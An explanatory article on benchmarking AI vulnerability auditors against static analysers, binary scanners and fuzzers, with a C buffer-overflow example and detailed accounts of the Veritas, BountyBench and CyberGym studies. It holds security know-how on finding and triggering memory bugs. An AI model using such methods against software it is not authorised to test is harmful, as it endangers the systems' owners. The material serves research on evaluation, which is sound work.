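# Comparing AI code auditors fairly with static analysers, binary scanners and fuzzers

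## The four kinds of tool and how they are scored

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash the program, read private data or run code on the machine. Three established kinds of tool look for such flaws. Static analysers examine source code without running it, binary scanners examine compiled code without the source, and fuzzers run a program on many generated inputs and record the crashes. Agentic auditors, a newer kind, are language models that read code, call tools and report vulnerabilities, choosing their own next steps. Vulnerability detection accounts for 32% of the papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of such agents.

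Researchers who propose an agentic auditor usually compare it with one or more of the older tools as baselines. The tools take different inputs and stop for different reasons, so any result depends partly on how the researchers set up the runs.

### A small bug in C

The function below reads a length `n` from a file, reserves memory for a table of `n` integers and sets each entry to zero.

```c
int *read_table(const char *path) {
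    size_t n;
    FILE *f = fopen(path, "rb");
    if (f == NULL || fread(&n, sizeof n, 1, f) != 1)
        return NULL;
    int *table = malloc(n);           /* reserves n bytes */
    if (table == NULL)
        return NULL;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        table[i] = 0;                 /* writes n integers */
    return table;
}
```

An integer usually takes four bytes, so the table needs 4 × `n` bytes, but the program reserves only `n`. If the file gives a length of 100, the program reserves 100 bytes and writes 400, so the last 300 overwrite whatever is next in memory. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as reading or writing outside a buffer's intended boundary. This example is an out-of-bounds write, which is more dangerous than an out-of-bounds read because an attacker who controls the overwritten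 memory can often take over the program.

### Static analysers

A static analyser takes in source code and usually has to be able to parse or compile it. Some analysers match patterns in the program's text, and others track the values that variables could hold. The Clang Static Analyzer, which comes with the Clang compiler for C and C++, tracks values through symbolic execution. It steps through each path in the code, represents unknown values with symbols, and records what each branch implies about them. *Bounds Checking with the Clang Static Analyzer* (Nagy, 2026) gives an example in which the analyser warns about a function that reads entry `x` of a ten-entry array after checking that `x` is at least 10. The analyser does not warn if the function reads entry `x` without a check, because it assumes that callers pass a valid index.

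The same caution should make the analyser miss the bug in `read_table`. The buffer's size is a symbol with no known value. On the second pass through the loop, the analyser has established only that `n` is at least 2, and the write begins four bytes into the buffer. That is out of bounds if `n` is 3 and in bounds if `n` is 100. According to LLVM's *Available Checkers*, the analyser's manual, the bounds check treats such undecided accesses as safe. If a user turns on taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources such as files, the bounds check also reports an access whose index is marked. Here the index is the counter `i`, which starts at zero and never takes its value from the file, so the bounds check should still report nothing. A related optional check would warn at the `malloc` line that an attacker could request a huge amount of memory. That warning is correct and appears four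 lines above the faulty write, but it describes a different problem.

Another analyser, Semgrep, might do better with much simpler checks. It matches patterns in the structure of code, so it would flag the line if someone had written a rule for `malloc` calls that allocate a table of integers but omit the size of an integer.

A static analyser's report gives the file, line and type of fault, often with the path that leads there. A run ends when the analyser has applied its rules to the code or reached its internal limits.

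### Binary scanners

A binary scanner starts from the compiled program, where the names `table` and `n` may be gone and the loop has become a few machine instructions that store four bytes and move an address forward by four. The open-source scanner cwe_checker, developed by fkie-cad, first translates the executable into a more regular form with Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency. It then runs a set of checks, each for one type of weakness. For out-of-bounds access, its documentation describes an analysis that infers what each pointer may point to and tests whether an access may fall outside that object.

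In `read_table`, the file again decides the buffer's size, so the scanner has no fixed boundary to test against, and the outcome depends on how the check treats an unknown size. A separate check covers integer overflow before an allocation, but it does not apply here because `malloc(n)` contains no multiplication. According to the *cwe_checker* GitHub page, users should expect both false alarms and missed bugs.

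A binary scanner reports addresses and symbols. As DefectDojo's *cwe_checker* documentation notes, a binary has no source file or line to report, so anyone comparing the scanner's findings with a list of source-level bugs has to translate them first. Like a static analyser, the scanner stops when its checks are complete.

### Fuzzers

A fuzzer needs a program it can run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that most fuzzers share. The user supplies some starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, alters it, runs the program on the result and records whether the program crashed and, in some fuzzers, which branches it took. If the program behaved in a new way, the fuzzer keeps the altered input for further changes. Either way, the loop then starts again.

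Once the fuzzer reaches `read_table`, the bug is easy to trigger, since any file with a length of one or more causes the bad write. The program may still not crash, because memory allocators tend to round requests up and a short overrun can land in the spare bytes. People who fuzz C programs therefore usually compile them with AddressSanitizer, an option that adds a check to memory accesses and halts the program at a bad one. With it, an ordinary seed file would probably expose the bug within seconds. But if the program called `read_table` only after verifying a checksum over the whole file, nearly every altered input would fail the checksum, and the fuzzer might run for days without executing the loop on anything new.

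When a fuzzer finds a crash, it gives the user an input that reproduces it. The fuzzing loop has no built-in end. Klees and colleagues list two reasons for a fuzzer to stop, which are reaching a goal, such as a first crash, and reaching a timeout. The popular fuzzer AFL keeps looking for more crashes after it finds one, and users of its successor, AFL++, end a run by pressing Control-C, according to its instructions.

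### Agentic auditors

An agentic auditor uses whatever its operator gives it, which may include source code, a binary, a build system and a debugger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple version at the AI company Anthropic. They put a project and its source code in an isolated container, ran the coding agent Claude Code there, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The agent typically read code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test for it, and repeated these steps as needed. It finished by either stating that no bug exists or providing a bug report with a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the bug.

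On `read_table`, such an agent might search the project for calls to `malloc`, notice that this one omits the size of an integer, write a file with a length of 100, and run the program under AddressSanitizer to confirm the candidate, a suspected vulnerability. It could also fail in ways that the other tools do not. It might never open the file. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, traced one missed memory leak to a source file of more than 17,000 lines, where keyword searches by Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex never found the project's own allocation function. The agent might also find the right lines but reason badly about them. Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, show that Claude Code dismissed a real bug similar to the one in `read_table` because it noted that the allocation and the loop depended on the same number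 but overlooked the bytes per entry.

The agent usually decides when to stop, although a study may also cap its time or spending. Some auditors leave the model less freedom. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works on source code without needing to compile it. The tool picks starting points such as null values, questions a model about one function at a time, follows the value into other functions where relevant, and checks each report before releasing it. It stops when it has followed every starting point. A tool can also combine categories. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) presents a team of agents that passes suspected flaws to existing fuzzing software for confirmation.

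### Recall, precision and false positives

To score these tools, researchers compare the reports with ground truth, a list of vulnerabilities already known to exist in the code. A true positive is a report that matches a listed vulnerability, and a false negative is a listed vulnerability that the tool missed. A false positive is a report that the study counts as wrong. Two ratios follow:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

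precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a program has ten listed bugs and two tools examine it, with no duplicate reports.

| | Reports | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Tool B | 40 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/40 = 20% |

Tool B finds more of the bugs but leaves its user with 32 false alarms to sort through. Differences between real tools can be larger. Li and colleagues compared tools on 35 known null-pointer bugs in C and C++. The static analyser CodeQL reported 12 of the bugs (34% recall) among 1,110 warnings (about 1% precision), while Codex reported 22 among 60 warnings.

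Recall counts only the bugs on the list. If one of Tool A's two unmatched reports turns out to be a real bug that nobody had listed, the tool's recall stays at 60%. Some studies would still count that report as false, leaving precision at 75%, while others would count it as correct, raising precision to 87.5%.

### How two runs can be unequal

Six differences can separate the runs in a comparison:

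- Input: one tool may read the source code while another has only the compiled program.
- Information: one run may come with facts about the project or the bug, such as which functions allocate memory, that another tool has to discover.
- Configuration: the choice of checks, seeds, prompts or underlying model may suit one tool better than another.
- Search scope: one tool may have to cover a whole project while another covers a few files.
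- Budget: the runs may differ in the time, money or computing power they may use, and in how much they do use.
- Scoring: a crashing input and a written explanation call for different kinds of matching, and the rules may be more lenient towards one of them.

No study can remove all six. No single input works for every tool, because a fuzzer needs an executable, a binary scanner cannot process C source, and a source-code analyser cannot use a stripped binary. Equal time is just as hard to arrange. An analyser that finishes in ten minutes gains nothing from the rest of an eight-hour allowance, and cutting the fuzzer to ten minutes would make its result meaningless, given that Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours. Removing one inequality can also create another. Recompiling a program with AddressSanitizer helps the fuzzer detect bad writes, but it requires source code, which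 the binary scanner does not get.

### Comparing products and comparing methods

Which of these differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. A maintainer choosing a tool wants to know which works better in normal use, so the comparison should give each tool its normal inputs, sensible settings and the whole project. If an agent does better because it can build and run the code, that counts in its favour, since the maintainer will get the same benefit.

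A researcher who claims that a new technique causes an improvement is making a claim about the method, and has to keep everything else as equal as possible. If a new auditor beats an older one while running on a newer language model, the model may account for the whole lead. Li and colleagues therefore ran each specialised detector twice, once with the model from its original paper and once with the more recent GPT-5.4. They ran Codex and Claude Code much as their makers ship them, but with internet search switched off, so their study compares products as well as methods. Codex found 66 of 110 known C and C++ bugs and Claude Code found 65, but the two run on different models, so these results are evidence about the products only. RepoAudit found 2 using the same GPT-5.4 as Codex, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap between those two.

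RepoAudit trailed Codex partly because it had less information. Its default settings cover only a limited set of common functions for allocating and freeing memory, and many large projects write their own. When Li and colleagues supplied complete lists of these functions for the 50 memory leaks in the set, RepoAudit went from 0 leaks found to 24 and Codex from 34 to 45, which narrowed the gap from 34 to 21. CodeQL, which uses no language model, rose from 3 to 28 with the same help and stayed slightly ahead of RepoAudit.

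## One comparison in full: the Veritas study of 2026

In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran static analysers, a binary scanner, a fuzzer and several agentic auditors on the same 20 bugs, as baselines for a new auditor called Veritas. Veritas looks for out-of-bounds reads and writes in stripped binaries, which are executables without the names of their functions and variables. It found 18 of the bugs. Most of the baselines could read the source code, and the best of them, Claude Code, found 7.

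### How Veritas works

Veritas has three stages. The Slicer, which uses no language model, translates the binary into LLVM IR, a low-level code that compilers such as Clang use internally. It then traces data from the points where the program reads outside input to the memory accesses that this data could push out of bounds, and keeps a path only if it can follow the data through every function. In the Discover stage, GPT-5.4 reads the functions on each path in order. The prompts contain decompiled C for every function. They also contain the IR for the first and last functions, but usually not for those in between. If the model concludes that the final access can go out of bounds, the path becomes a candidate. The Validator is a group of agents that write a test input, run the program under a debugger or the memory checker Valgrind, and change their plan if the result is inconclusive. They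 stop when they confirm the candidate, rule it out or reach a fixed number of rounds.

A bug in matio, a library for MATLAB data files, illustrates the stages. The library reads a count from a file, reserves eight bytes for each item and then writes that many eight-byte pointers. The multiplication wraps round to zero at 2^64, so a count of 2^61 would make the library reserve no space. The Slicer linked the read of the count to the write of the pointers, two functions later. In Discover, GPT-5.4 identified that the size could wrap while the loop still ran for the full count. The Validator then ran the program, and Valgrind reported an eight-byte write just past a block of size zero. Claude Code had dismissed this same bug, even with the source code.

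The Slicer exists because many memory bugs involve functions that never call one another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of CVE-2020-13790, a flaw in a reader for PPM images. One function creates a shared record. Another adds a lookup table to the record, sized by the maximum pixel value declared in the file. A third looks up each pixel in the table without checking it against that maximum. A tool that only follows calls between functions cannot connect the size of the table to the lookup.

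Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters on their own 20 bugs. Following calls for four steps reached every faulty memory access, but it brought in 409 functions on average and correctly connected the input to the access for only 6 bugs. The Slicer connected them correctly for all 20, with about five functions per path.

### The benchmark

The 20 bugs come from 14 commits (saved versions of the code) across 10 open-source projects. Most of the projects read or convert files, such as images, audio and technical drawings. The projects range in size from ezxml, with 33 functions, to libredwg, where one of the two versions has 2,757 functions and more than four million IR instructions.

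Zheng and colleagues built their own benchmark because existing collections usually label only a vulnerable program, a commit or a crashing input. To score whether a tool had explained a bug correctly, they needed a record of the whole path from the input to the faulty access. They drew bugs from two existing collections, SEC-Bench and ARVO, and from projects with published vulnerabilities. Each bug had to meet four conditions: an input triggered it reliably, the project compiled into a working program, the fault survived compilation, and the binary retained enough structure for someone to check the path.

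For each bug, the Veritas team reproduced the published crash, collected evidence with AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, and recorded where the attacker's data enters, how it travels and where it does damage. One author wrote each annotation and another checked it. They say the benchmark is small because this work took more than 40 person-days. They compiled every project without optimisation and then stripped the binaries.

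### The baselines

Six of the nine baselines appeared in the previous section: Semgrep, cwe_checker, AFL++, RepoAudit, Codex and Claude Code. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, uses formal logic to analyse memory use across functions.

The other two are versions of Claude Code with added skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of work. Zheng and colleagues added both in a later version of the study. CC-source-skill reads source code and uses *c-review*, a C and C++ security review from the security company Trail of Bits, and a skill for rejecting false alarms. CC-binary-skill works on the same stripped binaries as Veritas with the same binary-analysis tools, but without the Slicer's paths. It also uses a skill that Zheng and colleagues wrote for finding out-of-bounds bugs.

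| Tool | Input | Configuration | Scope | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Infer | Source | Logic-based analysis across functions | Whole project | None stated |
| Semgrep | Source | Expert rules for out-of-bounds bugs | Whole project | None stated |
| cwe_checker | Stripped binary | Data-flow analysis and symbolic execution | Whole binary | None stated |
| AFL++ | Program recompiled from source | Instrumentation, sanitizers and 5 seeds | Whole program | 8 hours on 3 cores for each bug |
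| RepoAudit | Source | GPT-5.4 | Files on the bug's path | None stated |
| Codex | Source, with permission to build and test | GPT-5.4 | Whole project | 2 hours |
| Claude Code | Source, with permission to build and test | Opus 4.6 | Whole project | 2 hours |
| CC-source-skill | Source | Claude Code with two general review skills | Whole project | None stated |
| CC-binary-skill | Stripped binary | Claude Code with Veritas's binary tools and a custom skill | Whole binary | None stated |
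| Veritas | Stripped binary | GPT-5.4 in Discover | Whole binary | A maximum number of validation rounds |

### Results

Infer, Semgrep and cwe_checker found none of the 20 bugs. cwe_checker produced no applicable result for three of them, in libheif and libredwg, and Zheng and colleagues counted these as missed. The results for the other tools are below.

| Project | Bugs | AFL++ | RepoAudit | Codex | Claude Code | CC-source-skill | CC-binary-skill | Veritas |
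|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matio | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| libexif | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| libsndfile | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| giflib | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| libheif | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| libtiff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| jhead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ezxml | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| libredwg | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
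| faad2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Recall | | 10% | 30% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 25% | 90% |

Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation for each kind of tool. The analysers and the scanner rely on fixed rules and cautious approximations that do not capture how size and index relate in these bugs. AFL++ rarely reached the right path and memory state in the time it had. Codex and Claude Code explored widely without a clear direction. RepoAudit missed data that travels through shared records.

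Together, the baselines found between 13 and 15 of the 20 bugs, while the best single baseline found 7, because they did not all find the same ones. CC-binary-skill found two bugs, one in libsndfile and one in libheif, that none of the baselines with source code found.

Matio is the only project where a baseline beat Veritas. RepoAudit found all five matio bugs and Veritas found three. In both misses, the decompiler, RetDec, failed to recover part of the code that sets up a local object at the start of a function. The Slicer still found the correct path, and GPT-5.4 correctly identified a missing bounds check but underestimated the object's size. Zheng and colleagues counted both bugs as missed because the reports gave the wrong condition for triggering them. The Validator did not catch the error, and the two reports became false positives.

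Matio also supplies a quarter of the benchmark's bugs, and RepoAudit ranks second among the baselines only because of them. On the 15 bugs in other projects, RepoAudit found 1, Codex 4, CC-binary-skill 5, Claude Code 6 and Veritas all 15.

### Choices that help the baselines

Zheng and colleagues included source-code tools as "strong reference points", although Veritas works only on binaries. Source code gives a tool names, types and the declared sizes of objects, and the two matio misses show that a tool can miss a bug when it lacks a size. Even with source code, a tool can get the analysis wrong, as Claude Code did on the other matio bug.

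Zheng and colleagues also helped RepoAudit by confining its search to the files on each bug's path, which number between one and five per commit. They did this to limit costs, and they describe the setting as favourable to RepoAudit.

They also used RepoAudit on a type of bug it was poorly suited to. Guo and colleagues designed and tested it for null-pointer dereferences, memory leaks and uses of freed memory, and they limited it to following data across four functions. *BUGSCOPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended RepoAudit to handle out-of-bounds bugs and confined it to the file with the bug. There, it found 8 of 9 known memory leaks but only 2 of 12 out-of-bounds bugs. Unfamiliarity with the tool is an unlikely reason for the poor result, because the lead authors had built RepoAudit themselves. RepoAudit's score in the Veritas study therefore reflects both the help it got with the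 bug's location and its poor fit for the type of bug.

Some of the other baselines got smaller advantages. Semgrep had expert rules for out-of-bounds bugs. AFL++ ran on programs recompiled with sanitizers, the family of checks that includes AddressSanitizer.

The skills in CC-source-skill should have helped too, but that version found two fewer bugs than plain Claude Code, a difference small enough to be chance. Zheng and colleagues say this is because the skills do not target reasoning about allocations, bounds and unsafe accesses. That is only partly convincing, because Trail of Bits puts memory corruption and integer overflows first in its description of c-review. The explanation fits the other skill better. The study calls it fp-review, and it is probably Trail of Bits' *fp-check*, which is for verifying suspected bugs. Trail of Bits instructs users not to use it to search for new ones,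 so it could reduce false alarms, but there was little reason to expect it to raise recall.

### Choices that may help Veritas

Zheng and colleagues capped the running time of some baselines but state no time limit for Veritas, only a maximum number of validation rounds. Codex and Claude Code had two hours, and AFL++ had eight hours on three cores for each bug. Zheng and colleagues present the fuzzing limit as normal practice for studies with bounded costs, but one of the two papers they cite for it is by Klees and colleagues, who recommend at least 24 hours. The two-hour cap would have hurt Codex and Claude Code only on runs that reached it, and their average times suggest that both usually finished sooner.

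The unoptimised builds may matter more. Without optimisation, a compiler translates the source almost line by line, keeps functions separate and stores most variables in memory. An optimising compiler often merges small functions into their callers, keeps values in processor registers and removes unnecessary steps, so a decompiler has less to work from. Developers normally optimise the software they release. Zheng and colleagues chose unoptimised builds to preserve program structure under controlled conditions, and leave optimised binaries to future work. Unoptimised builds make the task easier for Veritas and the other tools that read binaries, but do not affect tools that read source code.

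Some evidence suggests that Veritas can work outside these conditions. Zheng and colleagues also ran it on macOS and found a new out-of-bounds read in a 3D scene library that Apple presumably compiled with optimisation. The library reads an index from a model file and uses it without checking it against the length of the list. The Validator made a file with an index of more than 16 million, and the program crashed. The bug is now listed in the public CVE catalogue. This shows that Veritas can find a bug in released software, but its recall there can't be estimated because nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

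The selection of bugs may also favour Veritas. All 20 are of the type it was built to find, and it would need new rules for tracing data and new runtime checks to find other types, such as uses of freed memory. Every bug also had to leave enough structure in the binary for a person to check its path, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may tilt the benchmark towards bugs whose paths a tool can recover. A tool that reads source code does not need to recover a path from the binary, so this condition excludes some bugs that such a tool might have found and Veritas would have missed.

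CC-binary-skill is the baseline with the set-up closest to that of Veritas. It had the same unoptimised binaries, the same analysis tools and instructions for the same type of bug, but it found 5 bugs while Veritas found 18, so the builds alone cannot explain the gap. But the two systems run on different models, Opus 4.6 for Claude Code and GPT-5.4 for Discover. The selection of bugs could also favour Veritas, because its Slicer was built to trace the kind of path that every bug in the benchmark had to have.

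## What each tool is given to work with: source, binaries, hints and prior knowledge

In the Veritas study, Claude Code found 7 of the 20 bugs from source code, while Veritas found 18 from stripped binaries. People usually argue that a binary tool has passed a harder test if it beats source-code tools. That argument depends on source code always being at least as useful as the binary made from it.

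### What compilation removes

Tools that analyse binaries often start with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like C. For a stripped copy of `read_table`, a decompiler might produce the following (shortened here):

```c
void *FUN_00101209(char *param_1) {
    ...
    local_18 = malloc(local_30);
    ...
    for (local_28 = 0; local_28 < local_30; local_28++)
        *(undefined4 *)(local_18 + local_28 * 4) = 0;
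    return local_18;
}
```

The decompiler generated `FUN_00101209`, `param_1` and the `local_` names because stripping removed the originals. The name `malloc` survives if the program loads the C library at run time, because the program needs the name to find the function. The type `int` has become `undefined4`, which means four bytes of unknown type.

Compilation removes more information about local arrays and structures. A source declaration such as `char buf[64]` gives the array's size as 64 bytes. In the binary, the array is a stretch of the function's stack memory, and the decompiler has to infer where it ends. Veritas's two misses in matio came from underestimating such a size. The fields of a structure become distances from its start. Zheng and colleagues give the example `param_2 + 0x48`, which omits the field's name and length. They also use LLVM IR because it keeps each memory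 operation explicit, but it adds so many temporary variables that a language model has difficulty following it over a long path.

### When source code is not the easier input

In principle, source code gives a tool at least as much to work with as a binary, because anyone who has the source, the compiler and the build settings can produce the binary and decompile it. Codex and Claude Code had permission to build the projects. But an agent examines only part of what it has and can misjudge what it examines, so more information does not guarantee a better result.

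Sometimes decompiled code shows the important fact more clearly than the source does. The source of `read_table` contains `table[i] = 0`, and a reader has to remember from the declaration that each entry takes four bytes. The decompiled loop shows the multiplication by 4, a few lines below a `malloc` call that lacks it.

Function names in source code can also mislead an AI auditor. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) presents an agentic auditor that writes its assumptions into the code as checks and uses a fuzzer to try to break them. One of its examples is the function `IsProperColorSpace` in Little CMS, a colour-management library. The function seems to ensure that a pixel format fits a colour space, but for one wildcard value it returns true without comparing anything, and later code can then try to read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer. An agent that sees the call may conclude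 that the code is safe. A stripped binary would not contain the function's name, although an agent could still misread the logic.

A binary can also narrow the search. A repository often contains several programs, along with tests and documentation. For each commit, Zheng and colleagues picked one executable that contained the bug, such as `tiffcrop` from libtiff's tools. An agent given only `tiffcrop` has less to search than an agent given the whole repository, which also has to work out which program matters unless its prompt names it.

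Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on both source and binaries in the Veritas evaluation, which gives a rough test of how much the input matters. Plain Claude Code, working from source, found one bug in each of matio, libexif, ezxml and faad2 that the binary version, CC-binary-skill, missed. CC-binary-skill did better only in libsndfile and libheif, by one bug each. Both found the two giflib bugs, and each found one of the two libredwg bugs, though not necessarily the same one. Together they found 9 or 10 bugs, compared with 7 for the source version alone.

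The version without source did better on two projects, which is evidence against the strong form of the assumption. The results are weak evidence about which input is better overall. Excluding libredwg, the two versions differ on six bugs, four in favour of source and two in favour of binaries. If both versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 70% of the time.

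The comparison also changes more than the input, because plain Claude Code lacked CC-binary-skill's extra tools and out-of-bounds skill. Using CC-source-skill instead would not fix this, because its skills are more general.

| Claude Code's input | No added skill | General review skills | Out-of-bounds skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7 | 5 | Not tested |
| Stripped binary | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |

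Zheng and colleagues ran neither the same out-of-bounds skill on source code nor plain Claude Code on the binaries, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the input. The skill or the tools may account for the bugs found in libsndfile and libheif. They may also have hidden a larger advantage for source code.

The argument for Veritas still holds in a weaker form. Veritas leads plain Claude Code by 11 bugs, and nothing in these results suggests that binaries are easier by enough to explain that lead. If Veritas had led by two or three bugs, the claim that it passed a harder test would have needed much better support.

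### Instrumented builds and test harnesses

A fuzzer gets its information from running the program, so what it can observe depends on how the program was built. The Veritas study recompiled the projects to give AFL++ sanitizers and coverage instrumentation, which is added code that records the branches each input takes. AFL++ therefore depended on source code, even though it never analysed that code. AFL++ can also collect coverage from an unmodified binary, though more slowly, which would have been closer to Veritas's input.

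Many fuzzers also need a harness, a small program that takes the fuzzer's input and passes it to the code under test. Whoever writes a harness for a library must decide which functions an attacker could reach, what order to call them in and what form the data should take, so a finished harness contains the results of some security analysis. In the Little CMS example, the harness selects the wildcard value that defeats the check. A fuzzer using this harness has one of the bug's conditions in place before it generates any input, and an agent that reads the harness can see the unusual setting.

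Luo and colleagues gave every tool in their benchmark runs a designated harness. Claude Code's prompt asked it to audit the target and produce inputs that trigger vulnerabilities through that harness. This treats the tools alike and avoids arguments over whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. But it also directs an agent towards code that the harness can reach, and an ordinary audit may not provide that help. When Luo and colleagues later searched for unknown bugs in seven projects, they supplied no harness and also accepted logic flaws that cause no crash. The results from the two settings therefore measure different things, even though they come from the same auditor.

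Some tools also get feedback during a run, while a tool that can only read code has to predict how the program will behave. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a working copy of the vulnerable program, built with sanitizers. An agent can submit an input, see the program's output and try again. In one run, GPT-4.1 submitted a malformed image file that did not cause a crash, added one byte and then received an AddressSanitizer report of a buffer overflow.

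### Hints as measured doses of information

Some benchmarks deliberately vary the information they give a tool, which lets researchers estimate how much a hint helps. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from 40 vulnerabilities that organisations had paid rewards for, across 25 software systems. In the Detect task, an agent must find a vulnerability and write a script that exploits it. The script normally counts if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on a version where developers have fixed one of the listed bugs.

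Zhang and colleagues ran this task three ways, giving agents no hint, the class of weakness, or the class and the title of the original bug report. For a bug in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, the class was "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The title added that the bug let a user delete any organisation's project, which points to a particular feature. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each agent completed in up to three attempts. The last five agents share a simple design that Zhang and colleagues built.

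| Agent | No hint | Weakness class | Class and title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
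| Total of 320 | 13 | 24 | 76 |

(For DeepSeek-R1 without a hint, the table uses the study's headline figure. A more detailed breakdown lists 2.)

Giving agents the flaw's class as a hint nearly doubled the total, and adding its title then tripled it. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because an agent without a hint may find a real bug that is not on the list and get no credit for it. A title helps the agent understand the flaw, but it also identifies the bug that will count.

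Individual results vary a good deal by chance. Codex with o4-mini found bugs in gluon-cv and setuptools without a hint but missed both when it was given the weakness class. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a bug in zipp only when it had no hint. Luck is the simpler explanation, though extra information might occasionally distract an agent. The difference between 7 and 5 in the Claude Code comparison could also be luck.

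Zhang and colleagues distinguish between hints by whether a user could supply them before anyone had found the bug. A title can't be supplied that early, but a weakness class can, because a user could try each of the fewer than 1,000 classes in the standard catalogue. By the study's estimates, Codex with o3 cost about $2.40 per task with the class supplied, so trying 1,000 classes would cost about $2,400 for each version of a program, and trying a shortlist of 30 would cost about $70. They tested only the correct class, though, and a user working through a list would also have to deal with false alarms from all the wrong ones.

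A specialised tool has a similar hint built in. Veritas looks only for the type of bug its benchmark contains, as do CC-binary-skill's custom skill and Semgrep's expert rules. A comparison of methods should therefore give a general agent the weakness class in its prompt.

CyberGym gives agents more information and covers 1,507 memory-safety bugs from 188 projects. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Wang and colleagues tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-4.1 at four levels of information.

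| Level | Information in addition to the vulnerable code | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.5% |
| 1 | A short description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | The description and a trace of the function calls that led to the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of the above, the fix and the fixed code | 17.1% |

At level 3 the agent has the exact lines that developers changed to remove the bug, yet it failed on about 83% of the tasks, so finding the flaw was evidently not the only obstacle. At level 1, the same agent succeeded on 43.5% of bugs whose known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, but on only 11.1% of those with inputs of 10 to 99 bytes, and on an even smaller share of those with longer inputs. Knowing where the bug is helps little if the agent can't construct a valid file. If a study instead asked for a written explanation of the bug, the fix would reveal most of the answer. The value of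 a hint therefore depends on what the study counts as success.

Both sets of results come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The best configuration in the CyberGym study, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, reached only 22.0% at level 1 on a sample of 300 bugs. Stronger models may gain less from hints because they find the right code unaided, or more because they can turn a location into a working exploit. Zhang and colleagues expect that as performance with full information reaches its ceiling, the settings with little information will become better for comparing agents.

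The newer *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) moves in that direction. Agents must find and repair weaknesses in 250 tasks. They receive the repository and a description of its threat model, but not the type of weakness, its location or the number of vulnerable places. Withholding the number matters because an agent that knows there is only one bug can stop after finding it. The threat model is still a hint, since it can indicate which inputs an attacker controls. Code-Augur has to work out a threat model from the code and documentation.

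### What a tool may already know about a bug

Most benchmarks use vulnerabilities that are already public, so a language model may have seen the description, the fix or a working exploit in its training data. An agent with internet access may also find these during the run. A correct report may therefore come from recall or search rather than from auditing the code.

BountyBench contains a clear case of online lookup. Claude Code could fetch web pages, and one bug title included the identifier CVE-2023-46219. The agent fetched the curl project's page about that vulnerability, received a summary of the affected versions and the cause, and then solved the task. It also searched twice for a bug in FastAPI but found nothing useful and failed that task. Zhang and colleagues found no other web requests, so lookup can explain at most one of Claude Code's ten successes when it was given a bug's title.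 A study can easily check logs for the pages an agent fetched, or prevent lookup by switching off web access, as Li and colleagues did.

A full copy of a project's history can also reveal the bug, because it may include the later commit that fixed it, often with a message explaining the fix. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the history only up to the vulnerable version.

Recall from training is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues searched their Detect logs for CVE identifiers and found them in 192 runs. The identifier was correct in 49 of these, but only 3 of the 49 succeeded, all on the curl bug whose title contained the identifier. Naming a vulnerability was therefore not enough to exploit it. However, the search would have missed an agent that remembered the faulty function without mentioning a CVE.

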